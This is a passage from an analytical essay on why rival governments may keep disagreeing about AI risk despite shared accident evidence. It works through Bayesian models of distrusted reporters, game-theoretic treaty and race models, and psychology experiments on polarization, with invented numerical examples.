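| 3 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
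| 5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The distrustful government loses trust faster because it started out thinking that the risk was low, and if the risk were low, a candid reporter would probably not have raised the alarm. After five alarms, its estimate of the risk is almost the same as it was after one, and the gap between the two governments' estimates has grown from 0.40 to 0.62. If the alarms never stopped, both governments would eventually decide that the reporter was slanted, since even a candid one should sometimes be reassuring. Each would then return to its original estimate of the risk.

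A reassuring report after five alarms makes both governments more worried. The distrustful government's estimate of the risk rises from 0.28 to 0.34, and the trusting government's from 0.90 to 0.94. A slanted reporter gives reassuring reports only a tenth of the time, so this one is good evidence that the reporter is honest, which makes the earlier alarms stronger evidence of risk. A reporter who wants a sceptical audience to take alarms seriously therefore gains from publishing the accidents that turned out to be minor.

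Evidence about the reporter would do much more than further alarms to end this disagreement. If an audit of the reporter's files proved to both governments that it was candid, the five alarms would put both above 0.99. Proof that it was slanted would return them to 0.6 and 0.2. Reports alone can also end the disagreement, but slowly. If the reporter is candid and the risk is high, 80% of reports are alarming in the long run, compared with 90% if the reporter is slanted. The two rates can be told apart, but the distrustful government reaches only about 0.72 after 50 reports in the 80% proportion and 0.96 after 100.

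### How governments come to trust different reporters

The example takes the two governments' opinions of the reporter as given. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, explain how two parties might come to trust different sources. In their model, people never learn the true answers to a series of questions, so they trust sources whose reports often match their own judgement, which they know is unreliable but believe is unbiased.

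A government might likewise judge a foreign laboratory's reports by whether they fit what its own officials think. Write a for the correlation between the officials' judgement and the truth, and b for its correlation with the position that their side prefers. Write α and β for the source's own correlations with the truth and with that position. The government observes that its judgement and the source's reports have a correlation of aα + bβ. It is sure that b is zero, so it attributes all of this to accuracy and divides by a:

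trust = α + bβ/a

Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.08. The officials' judgement is then mostly noise, and bias accounts for less than 1% of its variation. The government follows three sources.

| Source | Accuracy (α) | Slant towards the government's side (β) | Observed correlation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and neutral | 0.8 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.80 |
| Slanted towards its side | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.088 | 0.88 |
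| Slanted against its side | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.008 | −0.08 |

The government trusts the friendly source most, although that source is half as accurate as the neutral one. It treats the hostile source's reports as slight evidence of the opposite. A rival whose officials lean equally far the other way would trust the neutral source as much as the government does, but would trust the hostile source most and treat the friendly source's reports as slight evidence of the opposite.

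Although the bias is small in absolute terms, trust depends on b/a, which is 0.8 here, so the officials' bias is nearly as strong as their insight. If their judgement had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, the same bias would raise their trust in the friendly source only from 0.40 to about 0.50. The result therefore applies best to questions on which a government has little insight of its own, plausibly including whether future AI systems will be dangerous.

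Bias also makes people overrate their own judgement. If the government can see which answer its side prefers each time, it notices that its judgement matches that answer more often than chance would explain. Because it has ruled out bias, it concludes that its side is usually right and that its own judgement is more accurate than it is. In the example, it would estimate its accuracy at 0.113 or more, when the true figure is 0.1.

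Gentzkow and colleagues find that following more sources can either increase or reduce disagreement. Suppose one source is perfectly accurate and two others are slanted in opposite directions, each with an accuracy of 0.6 and a slant of 0.8. If b/a is 0.4, two opposed governments that each follow only their favourite source both choose the accurate one and don't disagree. If they follow all three, each combines them to suit its own leaning, and they disagree, but only by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. If b/a is 0.6, each government chooses the source slanted its way when it can follow only one, and following all three reduces their disagreement from 0.55 to 0.26. The last two figures assume that the governments nearly know their own accuracy.

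Gentzkow and colleagues suggest reducing the bias in people's own reasoning and promoting sources that both sides already trust. In their model, the distortion arises because the answers never become known. This implies that it would also shrink if the governments could score sources on questions that later have a definite answer, such as whether a reported fault reappears when engineers rerun the system. Telling officials to distrust their own judgement entirely would not work, because people in the model can never learn which sources are accurate and which are worthless or misleading unless they trust something in advance.

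People may also distrust a competent source because they doubt its motives. In *Status Distrust of Scientific Experts*, the philosopher Hugh Desmond argues that people of low status are vulnerable to collective decisions and can be justified in distrusting high-status experts who may not have their interests at heart. Such distrust can persist despite evidence for the experts' views and demonstrations of their competence. His argument concerns individuals, but a country that lags in AI is in a similar position when the leading country issues warnings. A better safety record would not remove the lagging country's doubt, but giving it a say in how to respond to warnings might.

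### Reporters who imitate candour

A distrustful government can also add to the disagreement by counting the same evidence twice. Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake *pre-screening*. People first use an expert's reports to revise their opinion of the expert, then use the revised opinion to decide how much weight the same reports deserve.

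In the reporter example, the distrustful government's trust correctly falls from 0.50 to 0.26 after the first alarm. A pre-screening government would then treat 0.26 as its trust before the alarm, and its estimate of the risk would rise to only 0.23 instead of 0.28. If it judged five alarms together this way, its estimate would end at 0.21, barely above where it started. The trusting government would end at 0.80 instead of 0.90, so both would be less worried than the evidence warrants.

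Hsiaw and Cheng study pre-screening, in which people use a report to judge its source's credibility and then use that judgment to interpret the same report. They find that pre-screening makes first impressions of credibility last, and that people who encounter the same experts in a different order end up disagreeing even if they started with the same beliefs. An earlier version of the paper concludes that too little trust is hard to undo. Their account suggests that, before reading a new report, a government should decide how much to trust the reporter from other evidence, such as the reporter's past record. This would make it harder to count the same report twice.

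A dishonest reporter who raises the alarm 90% of the time gives itself away in the long run. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) analyses a sender who wants its audience to take the wrong action and so sends the messages an honest sender would send if the truth were different. In the reporter example, this cleverer deceiver would raise the alarm 80% of the time when the risk is low and 20% of the time when it is high.

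Suppose 80% of reports turn out to be alarming. Either the reporter is candid and the risk is high, or the reporter is deceptive and the risk is low. The trusting government assigns these two possibilities prior probabilities of 0.54 and 0.04, so its estimate of the risk settles at 0.93. The distrustful government assigns them 0.10 and 0.40, so its estimate stays at 0.20 however many reports it reads. The meaning of findings also reversed in the earlier four-world example, but here someone has an interest in the reversal. An audience that started with more trust would do better if the reporter were candid and worse if the reporter were deceptive.

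Cheng and Hsiaw find that letting the audience check facts does not limit doublespeak. They suggest that a policymaker who expects doublespeak to mislead people might limit how many messages the sender can send. Restricting reports of AI accidents would be a strange policy, since it would also silence candid reporters. Evidence that the reporter doesn't choose would be more useful, such as system logs that an outside body collects automatically.

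Even when the logs of an accident are public, somebody has to explain them. Bauch and Foerster (2024), in *Strategic communication of narratives*, model a sender who knows how public data came about and offers an interpretation to a receiver who knows the sender has a stake in it. A developer explaining its own incident is in much the same position as the sender. The two governments could then agree on every entry in the log and still disagree about how far to believe the developer's account of the cause.

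### Opposite conclusions from the same report

In the examples with a reporter, a single alarm raised both governments' estimates of the risk. A shared report can also move two careful parties' estimates in opposite directions, as the near miss did earlier when the governments disagreed about its likelihood ratio. The psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 how this can happen to Bayesians when the meaning of the evidence depends on another question they disagree about. It can't happen if they consider only the hypothesis and the evidence, and agree on the likelihood ratio.

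Suppose an inquiry reports that it found no fault in an AI system. A thorough inquiry would report this with probability 0.2 if the risk is high and 0.8 if it is low. A compromised inquiry would report it with probability 0.9 if the risk is high, because there is something to hide, and 0.5 if it is low. Both governments accept these four figures. The first government starts with a probability of 0.4 that the risk is high and 0.9 that the inquiry was thorough. The second starts with 0.6 and 0.2. After the report, the first government's probability of high risk falls to 0.19 and the second's rises to 0.67, so the gap between them grows from 0.20 to 0.48.

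The remedy is to settle whether the inquiry was thorough or compromised. If both governments learned that it had been thorough, their probabilities would be 0.14 and 0.27, closer together than before the report. If they learned that it had been compromised, both probabilities would be above one half. A second inquiry by the same body wouldn't help much, because the governments would disagree about that one too.

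The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra argued in 2019 that people who polarize after seeing mixed evidence are not necessarily biased, because unbiased people with different background information may polarize too. On their account, people would move closer together if they learned more about what makes the findings ambiguous, such as how investigators chose which accidents to examine. More findings of the same ambiguous kind could drive them further apart.

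### Telling careful reasoning from wishful thinking

Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true. A government that wants to keep building AI has a reason to doubt alarming reports, so its rivals will suspect it of motivated reasoning. Its conduct may not show whether they are right. The distrustful government in the reporter example would look biased to most observers, because it believes reassuring reports and doubts alarming ones. Its trust in the reporter falls from 0.50 to 0.26 if the first report is alarming and rises to 0.87 if the first report is reassuring. But both changes follow from Bayes' rule and from figures that the trusting government accepts.

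Bayes' rule excludes some behaviour, because a Bayesian can't expect its own belief to rise or fall on average. The distrustful government starts with an estimate of 0.20. It gives a 61% chance to an alarm, which would raise the estimate to 0.279, and a 39% chance to a reassuring report, which would lower it to 0.077, so the average is still 0.20. A government whose estimate of the danger would fall whatever the next report said is not reasoning as a Bayesian, however plausible its explanation of each report. The test works only if officials write down the estimate they would hold after each possible report before they see the real one, because afterwards they can nearly always find a level of distrust that would justify their conclusion.

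A second test is to vary the order of the evidence, which may affect a pre-screener but makes no difference to a Bayesian who treats the reports as exchangeable. Experimenters can shuffle the order of reports for volunteers, but nobody can do so for a government.

Neither test detects a government that chose convenient priors and then reasoned correctly from them. The model by Gentzkow and colleagues makes motivated reasoning even harder to separate from Bayesian inference. They offer motivated reasoning as one possible cause of the small bias in people's own judgement, but people then make Bayesian inferences while wrongly certain they have no bias. In the example with three sources, the government would not have preferred the less accurate source without both processes, so neither fully explains its preference.

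## Game models of rivals who expect to go on disagreeing

What a government does today can depend on what it expects its rival to believe after the next few accidents. Acemoglu and colleagues analyzed several small games in which the players expect to see the same evidence and still disagree. They were writing about markets and bargaining rather than states, and two of the games imply nearly opposite strategies.

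### Buying now or after the evidence

The example in the 2016 paper is an asset that will pay 1 if a hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. The buyer gives the hypothesis a probability of 2/3, and the seller gives it 1/3. The buyer names a price, which the seller can accept or reject. They can trade now, or wait until both have seen an endless public record of findings.

The seller would accept 1/3 today. The buyer thinks the asset is worth 2/3, so trading now gains him 1/3.

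If the buyer and seller both know what the findings mean, the buyer gains nothing by waiting, so he buys at once. The record will convince them both of the truth, and the price will rise to 1 or fall to 0 along with his own valuation.

Now suppose that they interpret findings like the parties who expected 70% and 72%, so that each is almost certain that he will learn the truth while the other stays at the prior. The buyer thinks there is a 2/3 chance that he will learn from the record that the asset pays. The seller will still sell it for 1/3, so the buyer will gain 2/3. Otherwise the buyer will learn that the asset is worthless and won't buy it. Waiting is therefore worth 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 to him, which is more than the 1/3 he expects to gain by buying now, so he waits. The extra 1/9 is the loss he expects to avoid, a 1/3 chance of paying 1/3 for nothing.

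For trade to be delayed, the buyer has to expect the seller to read the evidence differently. In the 2006 working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that two parties with different priors trade immediately if they interpret findings in the same way. Each then expects more information to bring the other's opinion closer to its own. In the four-world version of the running example, the worried government expects a long record to raise the sceptical government's probability of inherent risk from 0.10 to about 0.41. A buyer in its position would expect the seller's price to rise, so it would buy now.

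The example suggests that two states might put off a deal both would accept today, because one of them expects accidents to prove it right and expects its rival not to notice. But waiting is free in the example, while states that wait for an AI accident have to live through it and may be racing in the meantime. Even in the example, a waiting cost of more than 1/9 of the asset's full value would end the delay.

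The buyer also waits for an endless record rather than one more accident. Suppose he trusts the 70% and 30% figures and the seller ignores findings. A single reassuring finding lowers the buyer's probability from 0.67 to 0.46, which is still above the seller's 0.33, so he would buy whatever the finding was. Waiting for it is therefore worth 1/3, the same as buying now. If the seller also accepts the figures, waiting is worth only 0.29. Parties who differ slightly, such as those expecting 70% and 72%, would need thousands of findings before their opinions separated again.

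The largest difference is that a waiting buyer profits if the seller stays mistaken, because the price stays low, while a worried government waiting for a treaty would rather see its rival persuaded.

### Waiting to persuade a rival

The working paper has a bargaining game that fits a treaty better. One party proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can accept or take an outside option whose value neither knows yet. The proposer expects this option to be worth less than the other party does. The proposer can settle now or wait for public evidence, but it loses something by waiting.

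Suppose that mutual restraint on AI would create gains of 100, and the worried government proposes the split. The sceptical government's outside option is to carry on racing, which is worth 60 to it if operator error is to blame for accidents and 10 if the risk is inherent. Its prior for inherent risk is 0.1, so it values racing at 55 and will reject any smaller share. The worried government thinks racing is worth only 15 to its rival.

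| What the worried government expects of its rival | Share it expects to concede after the evidence | Saving from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The rival will learn the truth | 15 | 40 |
| The rival will learn, with a 10% doubt about what findings mean | 39 | 16 |
| The rival will keep its prior | 55 | 0 |

The worried government waits in the first case and settles now in the other two if delay lowers its payoff by 20. It therefore has reason to put off a treaty if it is confident that accidents will persuade its rival, but if it expects the rival to go on disagreeing and explain away every accident, it should sign now on the best terms it can get.

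This game also simplifies a great deal by assuming that only the proposer loses from delay, that the proposer has all the bargaining power, and that both parties keep their agreements. In reality, a sceptical government might agree to restraint and then cheat because it expects little harm to follow.

### Shared interests, private doubts and biased reporters

Evidence can leave governments worse off even when they want the same outcome. In the working paper's common-interest game, the players receive identical payoffs and do best if they choose the same action. Suppose two governments must each adopt one of two safety regimes, containment rules or operator training. When both adopt containment, each gets 2 if the risk is inherent and 0 if operators are to blame. When both adopt training, each gets 1 if operators are to blame and 0 if the risk is inherent. When they adopt different regimes,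 each gets 0.5 whatever the cause.

Both governments put the probability of inherent risk at 0.6. If they choose now, both adopt containment and expect a payoff of 1.2. If they wait for evidence that both know how to read, they will pick the right regime together, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. In the version where they are uncertain how to read the evidence, each expects to learn the truth and the other to become sure of the opposite. They would then adopt different regimes and get 0.5 each, so both prefer to choose before the evidence arrives.

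The result depends on the extreme reaction discussed earlier, in which a surprised government takes a record as proof of the opposite of what it seems to show. If a surprised government returned to its prior of 0.6 instead, it would still choose containment. The two governments' choices would then match if the risk was inherent and differ if it wasn't. Waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4, which is less than 1.6 but still better than choosing now.

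Doubts about evidence can also determine whether rivals cooperate. Suppose that joining a pause in AI development is worth θ to each government if both join and θ − 1 to a government that joins alone, while staying out is worth 0. If both know that θ is 0.4, both joining and neither joining are stable outcomes. Now suppose that governments can learn from the accident record only the sum of θ and some distortion, such as how alarmist the investigators are, and that each has its own very good but imperfect private estimate of the distortion. The working paper shows, building on an example by the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, that each government will then join only if its estimate of θ is above about one half. A government whose estimate is at that threshold thinks its rival's is equally likely to be above or below it, so joining is worth θ − 0.5 on average.

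A pause worth 0.4 to each government therefore fails, although both would gain from it, and a pause worth 0.6 succeeds. The governments in this game start from the same prior and differ only in their private information. More accurate private estimates do not remove the problem as long as some error remains.

The last game in the working paper shows how doubts about the meaning of findings could arise. A media outlet collects and reports on a long series of signals. It may be honest or biased towards one of two hypotheses. In equilibrium, a biased outlet reports what an honest one would report if its favoured hypothesis were true, so readers cannot tell the two apart.

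Suppose the outlet is honest with probability 0.8 and biased in each direction with probability 0.1. After a mostly alarming series, the sceptical government's probability of inherent risk settles at 0.50 and the worried government's at 0.99, as in the four-world example. So an audience that does not doubt the underlying science but suspects a 20% chance of propaganda ends up in the same position as one that sees a 10% chance that findings mean the reverse of what they seem to.

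### Different priors in models of war

Most formal models of conflict assume a *common prior*, meaning that all parties start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), by Alastair Smith and Allan Stam, drops this assumption. In its model, states hold different beliefs about how a war would go, and battles give them shared evidence that brings those beliefs closer together until a settlement becomes possible.

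Suppose two states are disputing territory worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 10. State A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.3. A won't settle for less than 60 and B won't give up more than 40, so they fight. A settlement becomes possible once their estimates are within 0.2 of each other. If the stronger side wins 70% of battles and always wins the war, a lead of two battles for A narrows the gap to 0.23, and a lead of three narrows it to 0.12, which is close enough for them to settle.

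In a 2006 comment on the article, Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay objected to dropping the common prior. They argued that rivals can disagree about a war without having different priors, because each may have private information about its own army, and that a modeller who can give each side any prior has great freedom to fit whatever behaviour needs explaining. In a separate 2007 article, they showed that under a common prior, mutual optimism alone cannot cause a war that both sides must agree to fight, because each would take the other's willingness to fight as bad news about its own chances, much as in Aumann's result. Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011 that this argument depends on both sides having to agree, whereas one state can start a war by itself. A state can also speed up its AI programme without its rival's agreement.

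The usual defence of the common prior is that long shared experience produces it, and Acemoglu and colleagues attack that defence. They also cite the economist Faruk Gul, who questioned whether the assumption makes sense when there was never an earlier stage at which the parties knew the same things. Their results don't answer the complaint that modellers have too much freedom, though. Modellers now have even more, since they choose each side's view of what evidence means as well as its prior.

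The two accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when rivals exchange opinions. If the sceptical government's doubts come from private information, it should revise its view when it hears the worried government's estimate, because that estimate reflects things it has not seen. If its doubts come from a different prior, it learns nothing from the estimate. In practice, a government may also ignore the estimate because it thinks its rival is lying, which would look the same from outside as a different prior.

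Battles give rivals better shared evidence than AI accidents do. Both sides can usually tell who won a battle, and winning battles is closely connected to winning the war. An accident with today's AI systems is only indirect evidence of what more capable systems would do. Smith and Stam's mechanism therefore gives less reason to expect rivals to agree about AI than about military strength.

### What models of AI races assume

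Formal models of AI races mostly assume a common prior and give rivals no chance to learn from an accident. The best-known is *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has some capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the highest remaining performance wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster depends only on the safety level it chose. At a safety level of 0.7, that probability is 0.3. Every team knows this, but teams may not know how capable the others are. When rivals are hostile enough, the race becomes more dangerous as they learn more about each other's capabilities.

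Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) revisited that last result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In the 2022 draft, they trace it to the assumption that even a tiny lead in performance guarantees victory. If luck also plays a part, public information about capabilities often makes the race safer, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, though those who discover that they are close still cut corners. The states draw their capabilities from a distribution that all of them know, and they play only once, so the model has no accidents they could learn from.

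*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race in which two states gradually learn more about a technology over many periods. In each period, they decide whether to deploy it and in how powerful a version. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. The states see each other's progress and know the exact chance of disaster from each choice. In one numerical example with low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can build if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, an equilibrium exists in which neither state deploys anything while one is ahead. Making the technology safer can therefore raise the overall risk by encouraging states to use it.

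In that example, if one government thought the chance of disaster was 15% and its rival thought it was 25%, they would be on opposite sides of the threshold. The model does not cover this case. The two governments could not learn who was right by watching events, because a disaster ends the game.

Models from 2025 and 2026 have added doubt about the rival's conduct or character. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia that Clark (2026) summarizes in *Import AI 468*, models two firms whose work adds to the risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Both firms know how the risk depends on their technology, but neither is sure that the other is rational and would stop if its rival stopped. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster news about the rival can make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for confirmation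 that the other has stopped.

To a worried rival, a government that sincerely thought the danger was small would look much like a firm in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops. But accidents might change the government's mind, while the firms' characters are fixed.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies whether firms can agree to slow down when each takes time to detect cheating. A firm's profits rise with its own speed and fall with its rival's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm's own racing adds 40 percentage points a year to its growth, a rival's racing takes away 20, and slowing down halves both effects. If both race, each grows by 20 points, and if both slow down, each grows by 10. When racing adds less than 10 points a year to the risk of disaster, the firms would rather race together than slow down together. When it adds 20 or more, the agreement can hold however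 long detection takes, because cheating would add at most 20 points of growth even if it were never caught. Between 10 and 20, whether the agreement can hold depends on how quickly each firm would detect cheating.

In this model, better monitoring helps only if the firms think the risk is above the lower threshold. If one government in the same position put the added risk at 5 points and the other put it at 25, the first would prefer a race even if inspectors could detect cheating instantly. Embedded evaluators, which the paper mentions as a way of tracking a rival's internal work, would show what the rival was doing but not how dangerous it was.

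| Model | What the players are unsure of | What happens after a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| *Racing to the precipice* | Rivals' capabilities, in some versions | The game is already over |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Rivals' capabilities, in some versions | The game is already over |
| Stafford and colleagues | When each side's knowledge will grow | The game ends |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the rival is rational | All profits stop for good |
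| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Whether the rival is secretly racing | Profits stop |

Other recent work also assumes that both sides see the danger the same way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) works out when each of two countries would pause, depending on the capability gap between them and the risk of catastrophe, which it puts at 15%. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which both countries would rather cooperate but each would defect if the other did. Its argument that the United States and China would both prefer not to build superintelligence requires a non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or internal upheaval. A government that saw no such chance would not be in that dilemma.

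Tan comes closest to including accidents, because he considers warning shots. To slow the race, he suggests sharing the winner's prize so that coming second matters less. A government can see the point of this without accepting anyone else's estimate of the danger, which is an advantage when rivals disagree.

### Warnings that look like manipulation

In one recent model, the players do respond to evidence of danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two competing AI labs, each with a private system for detecting approaching risks. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning may suspect its rival of exaggerating the risk to slow it down.

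The paper finds a *hysteresis trap*, in which labs set their thresholds for action too high to be useful because they fear losing their place in the race. A simpler calculation shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose a danger would cost a lab 100, and a project costing 10 would remove it. If the rival did the same project, it would be worthwhile at any risk above 10%. If the rival did not, the lab would also lose a market position worth 30, and the threshold would rise to 40%. A warning that put the risk at 25% would therefore justify a joint project, but neither lab would start one alone. If the rival thought the warning was inflated and the true risk was 8%, it would refuse even a joint project.

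Disclosing only the most alarming evidence can make this worse by undermining trust in all the shared evidence. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it itself. This condition is hard to meet for a lab with a large lead, because its warnings concern systems that its rivals cannot yet build, and the same would apply to a leading country.

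In this model, the labs have to judge whether a warning is honest, so the model is closer to the earlier examples of distrusted reporters than to cases where rivals hold different theories of AI. The warnings also come before any accident and stay private until a lab discloses them.

### Putting accidents into a race

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no model in which rivals with different priors learn from AI accidents as they race. One may exist, but the models above do not cover this case.

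A rough version of such a model can start from the race described by Abraham and colleagues, with the invented numbers used earlier. In that race, a country holds back only if it expects the harm to itself from accelerating to exceed 20. Suppose the harm is 35 if the risk is inherent and 0 if operator error is to blame. The worried government expects harm of 31.5 and would hold back if its rival did. The sceptical government expects 3.5 and accelerates, so the worried government accelerates too.

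Accidents now happen during the race, with the same odds as in the original running example. The sceptical government will hold back once it puts the probability that the risk is inherent above 20/35, or about 0.57. Three more alarming findings than reassuring ones raise that probability to 0.59. If the risk really is inherent, reaching that surplus takes seven or eight accidents on average, and both countries race until then.

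With a 10% doubt about what findings mean, the sceptical government's probability never rises above 0.50. It never expects harm of more than 17.5, so it keeps racing however many accidents occur. Staged accidents of the kind described earlier could remove the doubt, and in this example they would do more to end the race than another hundred real accidents.

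## Experiments that show people the same evidence

In a race like the one just described, the outcome depends on how the sceptical government responds to an alarming finding. Nobody can test this experimentally on governments, but psychologists, economists and political scientists have run similar experiments on volunteers who disagree, giving them all the same evidence.

### The capital punishment studies

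Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, chose 48 of 151 Stanford undergraduates for their strong views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. The students saw each study's result and then a fuller account with criticisms of its method. On scales from −8 to 8, they rated how convincing each study was and how far it had changed their views. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online in 2014.

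| Average rating | 1979: supporters | 1979: opponents | 2014: supporters | 2014: opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported change in support for capital punishment | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

Both times, each side preferred the study that agreed with it, which Lord and colleagues called *biased assimilation*. Each side also reported that the two studies had strengthened its original view.

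A Bayesian can also trust a source less after a surprising report, as the distrustful government did, so the lopsided ratings don't prove bias. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and judged them weaker.

The reported changes are harder to interpret because the students were estimating how much their own minds had changed. Later researchers measured opinions before and after the reading. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that did this found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, called polarization "a real but infrequent outcome". Both statements can be true if a few people become more extreme while the group averages do not.

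Guess and Coppock mainly object that everyone in the 1979 study received the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group. Students who spend a session writing essays on capital punishment might harden their views whatever they read. In their own experiment, Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment both moved towards the evidence they received.

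### Urns and private information

In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) found that opinions diverged in a laboratory under conditions close to the theory. They used four urns, each with one compartment of red and green balls and another of black and white balls. In each compartment, one color outnumbered the other three to one. Group 1 consisted of the mostly red and black urn and the mostly green and white urn, while Group 2 consisted of the mostly red and white urn and the mostly green and black urn. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and participants bet on which group it belonged to.

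Each participant first saw one ball privately from the red–green compartment, and then everyone saw the same 14 public draws. The private ball doesn't help identify the group by itself, because each group has a mostly red urn and a mostly green one. But someone who saw red will take a run of black balls as evidence for Group 1, while someone who saw green will take the same run as evidence for Group 2.

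| Lead of black balls over white | Probability of Group 1 after seeing red | Probability of Group 1 after seeing green | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Without limit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The private ball corresponds to the governments' doubts about what accident findings mean. In the experiment, though, everyone starts from the same prior, and people disagree only because of what each has seen.

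The 48 undergraduates played in eight sessions of six, with three urns per session. A winning bet paid 10 points and the *n*th bet on a group cost *n* points, so someone who gave Group 1 a probability of 0.65 did best by placing six bets on it. For half of the 24 urns, all the public draws came from the black–white compartment, and disagreement grew over the rounds, as the theory predicts. For the other half, they came from both compartments, and disagreement became less frequent.

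After the last draw, participants saw how many bets everyone had placed on each group, and then bet once more. Those totals gave information about the private balls, so perfectly rational people who knew each other to be rational would now agree. Participants still disagreed about 9 of the 24 urns. On average, they gave their own earlier bets more than twice as much weight as other people's. About a fifth had bet heavily on one group after seeing only the private ball, which gave no reason to prefer either group. These people gave their own bets more than ten times as much weight as other people's. Participants whose first bets were correct came much closer to weighting the two equally.

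Participants were wrong to ignore other people's bets, since most earlier bets favoured the right group for 21 of the 24 urns. They discounted evidence when they had to infer it from other people's choices, but not when the experimenters showed it to them directly. If governments behave the same way, they would give more weight to a rival's logs than to its conclusions.

### Moving in parallel

Alexander Coppock, the political scientist who ran the replication with Andrew Guess, thinks such divergence is rare outside the laboratory. In his draft book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019), he argues that nearly everyone's views move in the direction of new information, and by similar amounts.

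In one experiment, Alexander Coppock and two colleagues gave some participants a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul proposing a flat income tax of 14.5%, and gave a comparison group no article. They ran it on about 1,000 Americans recruited online and on a sample of policy professionals such as journalists, lawyers and congressional staff. On a 7-point scale of support for a flat tax, Republicans and Democrats in the comparison group differed by just over a point in the online sample and by about 2.5 points among the professionals. In both samples, the article moved both parties towards the flat tax by between half a point and a point, so the gap between them remained.

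An article or advertisement usually has a small effect, about five percentage points, and between a third and a half of it remains ten days later. Coppock (2022) called backfire, in which information pushes people the opposite way, "rare to nonexistent".

Bayes' rule predicts parallel movement when people with different priors interpret weak evidence in the same way. Suppose one person gives a claim a probability of 0.40 and another gives it 0.60, and both read an article with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. They move to 0.44 and 0.64. The gap shrinks from 0.200 to 0.198, a change no survey could detect. Fifteen such articles, each with independent news, would take them to 0.91 and 0.96.

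Small parallel shifts in belief can therefore lead to either agreement or lasting disagreement, and a short experiment cannot show which will follow. In the example where the governments had a 10% doubt about what findings mean, alarming findings moved both towards the inherent-risk hypothesis, but a gap of 0.49 remained after unlimited evidence.

Agreement is less likely when the effects of evidence fade, just as it was when the governments halved the weight of old findings. If the same two people read one article every ten days, and half of the accumulated effect faded before the next article, the gap would stay near 0.19. Bayesians would forget in this way only if they thought the old information was out of date.

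### Whether lasting disagreement is a sign of bias

The political scientist Larry Bartels argued in 2002 that parallel shifts in opinion among American partisans showed bias, because Bayesians who interpret evidence alike should eventually agree. In 2009, John Bullock replied that this prediction assumes the thing people are learning about stays the same. Political parties change, and so do AI systems. Bullock concluded that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias. He thought most partisans were not Bayesians, although their reactions to new information were surprisingly consistent with the Bayesian ideal.

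Differences in certainty can also widen a disagreement for a time. In the Bayesian model that political scientists use most, a person's new estimate is an average of the old estimate and the evidence, each weighted by its precision. Suppose two officials rate the danger of AI at 20 and 30 out of 100, and a report puts it at 80. The first official is confident and gives the report a tenth of the weight, while the second is less sure and gives it half. Both move towards the report, to 26 and 55, but the gap grows from 10 to 29.

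Bullock (2007) argued that Bayes' theorem fits so many ways of thinking about politics that it is inadequate as a standard of rationality. Coppock makes the same complaint because a Bayesian with a suitable likelihood ratio can change a belief by any amount, in either direction, after a single message. Testing for bias therefore requires measuring the likelihood ratio as well as the beliefs. In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) pointed out that earlier studies of how voters learn political facts had not measured every input to Bayes' rule, which left the size of any bias uncertain.

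Experimenters can avoid the problem by fixing the probabilities themselves. In the 1960s, psychologists showed people draws from an urn whose contents were mostly red or mostly blue and asked which it was. Participants consistently revised their beliefs too little. If the two governments in the original example gave each finding half its proper weight, they would need about 30 accidents instead of 15 to bring their probabilities within 0.05 of each other.

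### Experiments about AI risk

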